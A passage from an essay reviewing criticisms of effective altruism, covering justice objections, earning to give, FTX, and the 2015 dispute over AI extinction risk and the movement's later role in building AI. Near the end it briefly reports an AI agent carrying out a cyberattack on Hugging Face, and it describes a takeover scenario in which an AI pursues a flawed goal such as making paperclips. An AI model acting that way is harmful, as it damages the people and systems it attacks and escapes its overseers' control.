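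Medicine fails as an objection about justice. As Halstead and colleagues observed, if DALYs leave out hope, they are a poor measure of welfare, and people who care only about welfare should want a better one. Much of Participation is also about measuring welfare, since an evaluator can return after five years to see whether the pipes still work. Its remaining claim is that people should run their own affairs even when this does nothing more for their welfare. Sweatshop shows that rights and welfare can conflict, but it is a weak objection to a charity that hands out nets. In Two villages, the donor gives up very little welfare for the sake of equality, so a mistake would do little harm either way.

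The ultra-poverty case is harder to answer. Nets may reach very poor people, but the staff of a net programme face the same choice whenever they decide whether to pay for the journey to the most remote village. If they always go where a pound produces the most welfare, they will keep leaving out the same people.

Gabriel proposed several remedies. Effective altruists could use equality and priority as tie-breakers when the estimates are too close to decide between options, though he admitted in a note that this would not change the result in Two villages or Ultra-poverty. They could audit the programmes they recommend for serious harm to individuals or groups. They could also fit their advice to donors' values, giving extra weight to the worst off for donors who want it and recommending programmes without objectionable trade-offs to donors who care about rights. A charity that did well under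 all of these values would be a safe choice for a donor unsure which are right. Only the extra weight for the worst off would change the result in Ultra-poverty, and somebody would have to decide how large it should be. GiveWell already makes a similar decision when it weighs saving lives against raising incomes.

### Trials, and who would have paid anyway

Gabriel also doubted that effective altruists were finding the programmes that improved welfare most. A randomised trial needs hundreds or thousands of people or villages to compare, so researchers cannot use one to test a national campaign. Trials are also poorly suited to projects that take decades. Evaluators who grow used to this standard of proof may overlook campaigning altogether. Gabriel noted that all but one of the charities recommended by GiveWell and Giving What We Can worked on tropical diseases, a field with many trials.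 He also worried that campaigning groups would be thought ineffective when nobody had found a way to test them.

Gabriel gave effective altruists credit for responding. GiveWell had distanced itself from the DALY and said it preferred conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis, and Open Philanthropy had used natural experiments to judge that campaigning for prison reform in the United States was cost-effective. He wanted them to go further by giving charities money and technical help to measure their results, and being more open about how much their own rankings left out.

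His other doubt came from the movement's own counterfactual reasoning. In December 2014 GiveWell estimated that GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor families, could use another $25 million to $30 million over the coming year. In March 2015 Good Ventures gave it $25 million. If small donors had given less, Good Ventures or another large funder might have given more, and the families would have received the same amount. In that case, a small gift mainly leaves the large funder with more money for other things. Kuhn had asked a similar question about the Gates Foundation in 2013.

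Gabriel considered why large funders do not already pay for everything. They may have good opportunities that are not open to individuals, or may not want a charity to depend on a single donor. Funders close to the movement may also want to leave some cheap ways to save lives for new recruits. He still thought it very likely that at least one large funder would step in if small donations fell.

Even then, the small gift does whatever good the large funder does with the money saved. If the funder's next project is 80 per cent as effective as GiveDirectly, the gift does 80 per cent of the good the donor expected. It would do much less if the funder left the money in the bank, and Gabriel noted that large foundations often struggle to spend what they have. His argument is a good reason to lower the estimates given to small donors, but not a reason for them to stop giving.

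### The giver's point of view

Srinivasan asked what you should do if you could spend a few hours either consoling a grieving friend or earning money for an effective charity. If you must do the most good, you should earn the money. A more relaxed effective altruist would let you stay with your friend, as long as you were doing enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan thought this was still a mistake, because you should stay on account of your friend's distress, regardless of how much you have given to charity.

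Srinivasan's other example came from MacAskill's book. He visited the Hamlin Fistula Hospital in Addis Ababa, which treats women with a severe childbirth injury, and hugged some of the patients, who thanked him for coming. He later decided not to give to the Fistula Foundation, the hospital's main charitable supporter, because he could help people more by giving elsewhere. He wrote that it was "arbitrary" that he had seen this problem and not another, and that favouring these women would be unfair to others. Srinivasan replied that it is also arbitrary which family and friends we have, and that those ties still matter once they are part of our lives. She suggested that even a brief hug might create such a tie. She also asked whether it was any fairer that these women had a condition too costly to be "worth" funding.

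Srinivasan then posed a dilemma. MacAskill encouraged people to do the most good possible, but also said they could enjoy a "cushy lifestyle" if they gave a lot. If effective altruism requires us to do the most good, we have to give up almost everything beyond subsistence. If it only requires us to make things better, every decent person already agrees, and it adds nothing new.

An intermediate position is that people may decide for themselves how much to give, but should make that amount do as much good as it can. MacAskill had already taken a similar line on careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), where he set aside what people are obliged to do and asked only what they have most reason to do in so far as they want to be altruistic. He later wrote in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that the definition was not meant to describe a fundamental aspect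 of morality. This position is far from trivial, because it implies that someone with £32,400 to give should not spend it on training a guide dog, which is advice of a kind that Berger and Penna had called imperialism. It also allows you to stay with your friend, because an evening with a friend is not a donation. But effective altruists who take this position can no longer say, as Singer did in 1972, that people who give nothing are doing wrong.

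In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan (2016) complained that critics such as Srinivasan and John Gray mostly repeated Bernard Williams's objections to utilitarianism from the 1970s. Williams argued that utilitarianism alienates people from their own projects and attachments by treating them as no more important than anyone else's. Gray, reviewing a book by Singer, wrote that many of us would hardly find life worth living in a world that valued our attachments only for their contribution to the general good. But Singer's argument about the drowning child starts from a widely shared intuition and does not assume utilitarianism. Peter Unger later reached a similar conclusion without relying on any moral theory. McMahan thought that critics had to show where these arguments go wrong.

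He also thought that the appeal to one's own life would excuse too much. If the fact that this is my life excuses me from saving a stranger, it should also excuse me for killing one when that matters as much to my projects. Most people would answer that killing is worse than letting die. That may be right, but critics would then have to defend that distinction on grounds other than the importance of one's own projects.

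McMahan is right that Srinivasan does not say what is wrong with Singer's argument, but that argument does not settle the hospital case. Singer argues that rich people should help strangers in great need, and MacAskill could have done that by giving to the women he met. To rule this out, MacAskill needs the further claim that donors may not favour people they happen to have met, which McMahan does not defend. McMahan's reply therefore does not answer the example, though a short visit seems a weak reason to pass up doing more good for people elsewhere. Singer himself was more flexible, suggesting that someone whose child had died of leukaemia might give a modest sum to leukaemia research and a larger one to a more effective charity.

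### Earning to give

Srinivasan applied the same reasoning to work. She wrote that you shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages even if the good effects would outweigh the bad, because it's your life and it matters what you do with it. This directly challenges earning to give, which MacAskill had defended by arguing that it makes the most difference.

In his 2013 paper, MacAskill estimated that a typical graduate would do 40 times as much good by donating from a well-paid, harmless job as by working for a charity. He guessed that the donations could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as effective as the one the graduate would have joined. He assumed that half the good done in the graduate's charity job would have happened anyway, which doubles the advantage from 20 to 40. He called these figures conservative, but most of the advantage comes from the factor of ten, and that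 factor disappears for a graduate who can get a job at one of the best charities.

MacAskill also argued that it is often better to take a "morally controversial" job, such as one in the arms industry, if it pays more. If an engineer turns down a job at a petrochemical company, for example, somebody else will take it and emissions will probably be no lower. He excluded "reprehensible" careers such as drug dealing. Srinivasan reports that he compared the philanthropic banker to Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis and saved 1,200 Jews. If Schindler had refused, another Nazi would have made the munitions and saved nobody. But Schindler needed his factory to save people, whereas a banker can usually earn money to donate in some less harmful way.

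In July 2015, 80,000 Hours explained in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* why it no longer thought that people could ignore the harm they do in a job. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. And if a job appears to do a lot of harm, taking it would still add a lot even if the true figure were only half as large. The post added that most moral theories that look beyond consequences forbid shooting a man even if a hitman is just about to shoot him. 80,000 Hours apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view. It still defended earning to give, mainly because some people are unusually good at making money and because donors can easily switch causes.

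Critics of finance thought the harm it did could be far larger than the donations. The blog of the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, quoted a man who said he had worked on Wall Street for more than three decades. He asked how much people in mortgage securitisation would have to give to undo the damage they had caused, and answered, "More than they have ever made."

Acemoglu's worry also applied to harmless jobs. He thought that effective altruism might slowly change what society regards as a meaningful life, so that people would admire a rich donor more than a community activist or a doctor in a war zone. He asked whether Bill Gates's life would have been more meaningful if regulators had let Microsoft build a stronger monopoly, which might have made him twice as rich and able to give twice as much. Acemoglu had no evidence that attitudes were changing. But 80,000 Hours' retreat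 from its earlier position does not answer him, because it concerned harm and he was asking what people should admire.

The most famous person to earn to give was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes a pseudonymous critic who had warned two months before the collapse that effective altruists relied too heavily on his money, and that any scandal would damage them too.

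MacAskill had not defended fraud, so the collapse does not refute the case for giving from honest work, and one man's crimes are weak evidence of how most such donors behave. The collapse does show that an estimate of the good a donor's money will do can leave out large harms, in this case the losses of customers and the damage to a movement that had come to depend on him. 80,000 Hours still listed earning to give among its top career paths in 2026, and its career guide had a section on harmful jobs.

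## The objection to the turn toward AI risk

By 2015 some effective altruists had concluded that the best use of money was to prevent human extinction, and the danger they talked about most was artificial intelligence. They had used the same expected-value reasoning that led others to favor bed nets against malaria. Dylan Matthews and Amia Srinivasan thought this reasoning must be flawed if it could lead from preventing malaria to preventing an AI catastrophe.

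### The conference at Google

Effective Altruism Global met at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Matthews went as a sympathiser who knew the movement mainly for its work on global health and farm animals. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalled his surprise that AI dominated the event. The main panel, on AI takeover, had Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small charity that studies the problem.

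Matthews's report for Vox, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), credited the movement with saving lives, but he thought it was losing interest in helping "actual people". Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with the risk of extinction. Boing Boing reprinted the calculation behind the remark. About 108 billion people had lived by 2015. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will reach about 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion will make up 0.0036 per cent of it.

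Matthews thought this reasoning was self-serving, because "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research would save the world. He thought it might also be self-defeating, because the obvious way to study dangerous AI was to do more AI research, which could bring the danger closer. His third objection was that it depended on Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates an expected-value calculation.

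Srinivasan discussed his report in her review the next month. She worried that people could use the method "to tell us exactly what we want to hear", and noted that technology investors such as Musk and Peter Thiel were funding research on existential risk. She wrote that the humanitarian reasoning of effective altruism ends in the conclusion that "more money needs to be spent on computers". That was a loose description of research into keeping AI under control, and the sums were small. Musk had given $10 million, less than half of what Good Ventures gave GiveDirectly in 2015.

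### Bostrom's calculation

The largest numbers came from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom estimated that 10⁵² people (a 1 followed by 52 zeros) could live in the future if humanity settles other solar systems and learns to run human minds on computers. Suppose the estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and somebody reduces the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is:

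10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

Bostrom put the value at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", and both Matthews and Srinivasan repeated this. That is 10²⁰ lives, but the correct figure is 10³⁰, so Bostrom understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. Reading "billion" in the old British sense, as a million million, does not correct the error.

A more cautious calculation in the same paper is correct. It leaves out space travel and digital minds and assumes 10¹⁶ future lives, so cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad quotes this calculation in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, though he thinks estimates of this kind are inflated. Bostrom's slip doesn't change the form of the argument, which is that the number of future people is so large that almost any reduction in risk outweighs anything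 a donor could do for people alive now.

Matthews replied that the same logic could defend almost anything. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) quotes his example of a wizard who says that humans will go extinct unless you give him $10 for a spell. You are almost sure he is lying, but with 10⁵² lives at stake, even a minuscule chance that he is telling the truth is worth an expected 10³² lives, so you ought to pay.

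Matthews also objected that the probabilities were "literally just made up". A $1,000 gift to MIRI might reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save an expected 10³⁵ lives, or by 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save far less than one. He did not believe that anyone understood the risk well enough to tell these cases apart, so the estimate of lives saved depended on which probability someone chose.

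In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander answered that 10⁻⁶⁶ is not a believable probability. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado lifts him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and the researcher has won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's lower figure. He argued that people may have to guess, but should check that their guesses are remotely plausible.

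At MacAskill's $3,400 a life, $1,000 of bed nets saves about 0.3 lives. If 10⁵² future people are at stake, the nets save more lives in expectation only if the gift to MIRI has less than about a 3 × 10⁻⁵³ chance of preventing extinction. That is less likely than Alexander's tornado, meteorite, bomb and tied election combined, so he was right about the zeros. But if no believable probability can change the answer, then the answer comes entirely from the 10⁵², and it is hard to see why you shouldn't pay the wizard too. Alexander agreed that such arguments were on very shaky ground, and said that people who worried about AI seldom used them. The calculation also depends on the gift lowering the risk. If the gift is just as likely to raise the risk by the same amount, its expected value is zero, however many people the future might contain.

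The case for work on AI does not depend on counting future generations. None of these writers made the following calculation. About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015. At $3,400 a life, $1 billion of bed nets would save about 294,000 of them, or 0.004 per cent. To save as many people in expectation, $1 billion spent on AI risk would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.004 percentage points, or one in 25,000. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the money would have to reduce that risk by 1/250 of its size. At GiveWell's later estimate of $5,500 a life, the threshold falls to 0.0025 percentage points. The threshold rises somewhat if we count years of life instead of lives, because nets mostly save young children.

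Nobody can measure whether a research programme has reduced the risk by that much, so Matthews's complaint about invented probabilities still partly applies. But one in 25,000 is far higher than the wizard's odds. Robert Wiblin had estimated a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging an American presidential election at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, and he had never heard anyone dismiss volunteering because the chance was so small.

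### Replies from inside the movement

Ryan Carey, an effective altruist who admired Matthews's earlier articles, answered the charges one by one. He noted that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had invented Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice to donors. He then addressed Matthews's doubts about whether such AI was possible, whether intelligence would be enough to dominate humans, whether AI systems would act as agents rather than mere tools, and whether anyone could define a "friendly" AI. Carey cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050. He added that humans dominate other animals through intelligence, and that a sufficiently powerful tool would let one person rule everybody else.

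Carey thought that doubts like these should lead to a probability nearer to 50 per cent than to 10⁻⁵⁰. This estimate is too high if the argument holds only when every doubt is resolved in its favour, since four independent steps at even odds give a probability of about 6 per cent. But 6 per cent is still far higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

In response to the charge that the research would defeat itself, Carey said that people worried about AI also did forecasting and lobbied politicians. The researchers among them wanted safety techniques to advance faster than the power of AI. Russell, for example, had called for more work on systems that learn people's goals by watching what they do. The strategy's success depends on whether researchers can improve safety without also making AI more powerful.

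As for self-interest, Carey complained that critics would call his side amateurs if they were not computer scientists and self-serving if they were. In *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, Wiblin (2015) wrote that the early adopters were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers. That corrects Matthews's joke but doesn't fully answer it, because MIRI's research was largely mathematics, logic and philosophy. People do tend to find their own skills important, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but can't show that it is wrong.

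Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism were more conciliatory. They wrote that effective altruists focused on AI were a minority, that it was indefensible to dismiss the suffering of poor people as a rounding error, and that the movement remained a "big tent". *How sure are we about this AI stuff*, a talk given at EA Global three years later (2018), supports their description of AI as a minority focus. It reported that only about 5 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI risk and that most members surveyed did not rank it first. But it also noted that 80,000 Hours and the Centre itself often promoted careers in AI safety, so Matthews had been right about where the movement was heading.

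### How Open Philanthropy came round

Open Philanthropy, then still a joint project with GiveWell, published its own assessment in August 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) described how an AI system could cause a disaster by pursuing a flawed goal exactly as programmed, and did not use Bostrom's 10⁵². In one of Bostrom's examples, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into paperclips. Open Philanthropy thought these particular scenarios were unlikely but the general kind of failure was plausible. It also worried about governments using AI for surveillance or war.

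In its assessment, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that much was unknown. Advanced tools might come before agents and change the whole situation. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so others might do the important work later and make early research redundant. But many AI researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years, and few people with expertise in machine learning were working on the dangers. Open Philanthropy concluded that the combination of extreme uncertainty, plausibility and very high stakes favoured preparing. This is an ordinary argument for insurance, and it would not justify accepting the wizard's offer, because the offer is not plausible.

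Holden Karnofsky, who ran the project, had been a sceptic for years. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met argued that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity, although MIRI itself consistently opposed such arguments. Matthews was probably reporting accurately what people at the conference told him, but Carey and Alexander were right that the organisations had better reasons.

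Karnofsky had been doubtful mainly because so few experts seemed concerned. He assumed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and in 2012 he guessed that one was the distinction between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues mostly had not considered the question. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. But Russell agreed with its central worry, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

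In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate on AI risk, and that this was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

### AI since 2015

Two of Matthews's doubts no longer stand. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models which could hardly program at all four years earlier now produce most of the code at the leading AI companies. These include Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where he is chief executive. AI is also no longer just a tool. In 2026 an AI agent carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

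Matthews changed his mind in stages. In July 2023 he profiled Anthropic for Vox in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, which called alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people ask, one of the most important challenges facing AI researchers. In April 2026 he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" in 2015. His explanation resembles Karnofsky's. He had assumed that if AI mattered that much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination.

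Matthews now gives much more weight to forecasts from the people he met at the conference and their circle. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted in 2024 that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. The actual figure was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. Srinivasan's line about spending more money on computers has come true, probably on a larger scale than she expected, though companies rather than charities are paying for most of it.

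Matthews's retraction is limited. He says he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would become hugely important, and he praises the work of several people who took it seriously. But we cannot infer from correct predictions about the technology how much any grant reduced the risk of extinction. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose forecasts often failed, so being willing to entertain strange ideas is not a reliable method by itself.

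Matthews has since joined Coefficient Giving, the funder he once wrote about. According to his staff page, *Dylan Matthews*, he arrived in December 2025, four months before the retraction, and works on grants for economic growth and abundance. Readers might discount his praise for the movement because of this job, but they can easily check the progress of AI without relying on him. Iason Gabriel, whose objections were mostly about justice, moved to Google DeepMind, where he works on the ethics of AI.

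### Did the movement speed AI up?

The retraction does not address Matthews's charge that work on AI risk could be self-defeating, which later events have made more serious. People close to effective altruism went on to build some of the most powerful AI systems. Amodei was a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time of its 2015 assessment. He later worked at OpenAI, where he co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then co-founded Anthropic. Chris Olah, whom Matthews met at the conference, was another co-founder, and Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, now shapes Claude's personality. A 2026 article from Vox Media describes Anthropic's outlook as heavily informed by the movement.

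In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj, who joined the movement in about 2013, argues that its members helped to create what they feared. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. Amodei and Paul Christiano, another early effective altruist, helped to invent it as a way of making AI do what people want. It also turned models that only continued a text into useful assistants, which companies could sell. The same technique advanced both safety and commercial AI, which is the difficulty with Carey's reply.

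henryaj's other example is scaling. A small group of effective altruists worked out early that language models improve predictably as they grow, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. By the journalist Karen Hao's account, Amodei pressed OpenAI to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer for a single model when many of his colleagues were sceptical.

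henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. The question is the one that MacAskill asked about bankers, and 80,000 Hours has already warned against assuming that a replacement would do the same harm. Even if others would have built these models eventually, a delay of a few years could have given safety researchers more time. It's also possible that developers with less interest in safety would have led the field instead. Without an estimate of either effect, nobody can say whether the movement's work on AI has lowered the risk on balance, or even rule out that it raised it.

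The charge of self-interest has become harder to dismiss now that some people who warn about AI own shares in companies that build it. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That limits their personal gain, but the company still needs to sell its models.

Amodei has pointed to occasions when Anthropic held back. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that it delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. When Anthropic temporarily changed its pace in 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A slowdown by one company reduces the danger much less if its competitors don't slow down too. Anthropic wrote in a blog post that some of its leaders and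 many of its employees had signed a letter asking for more coordination, and that it would soon explain how it planned to help.
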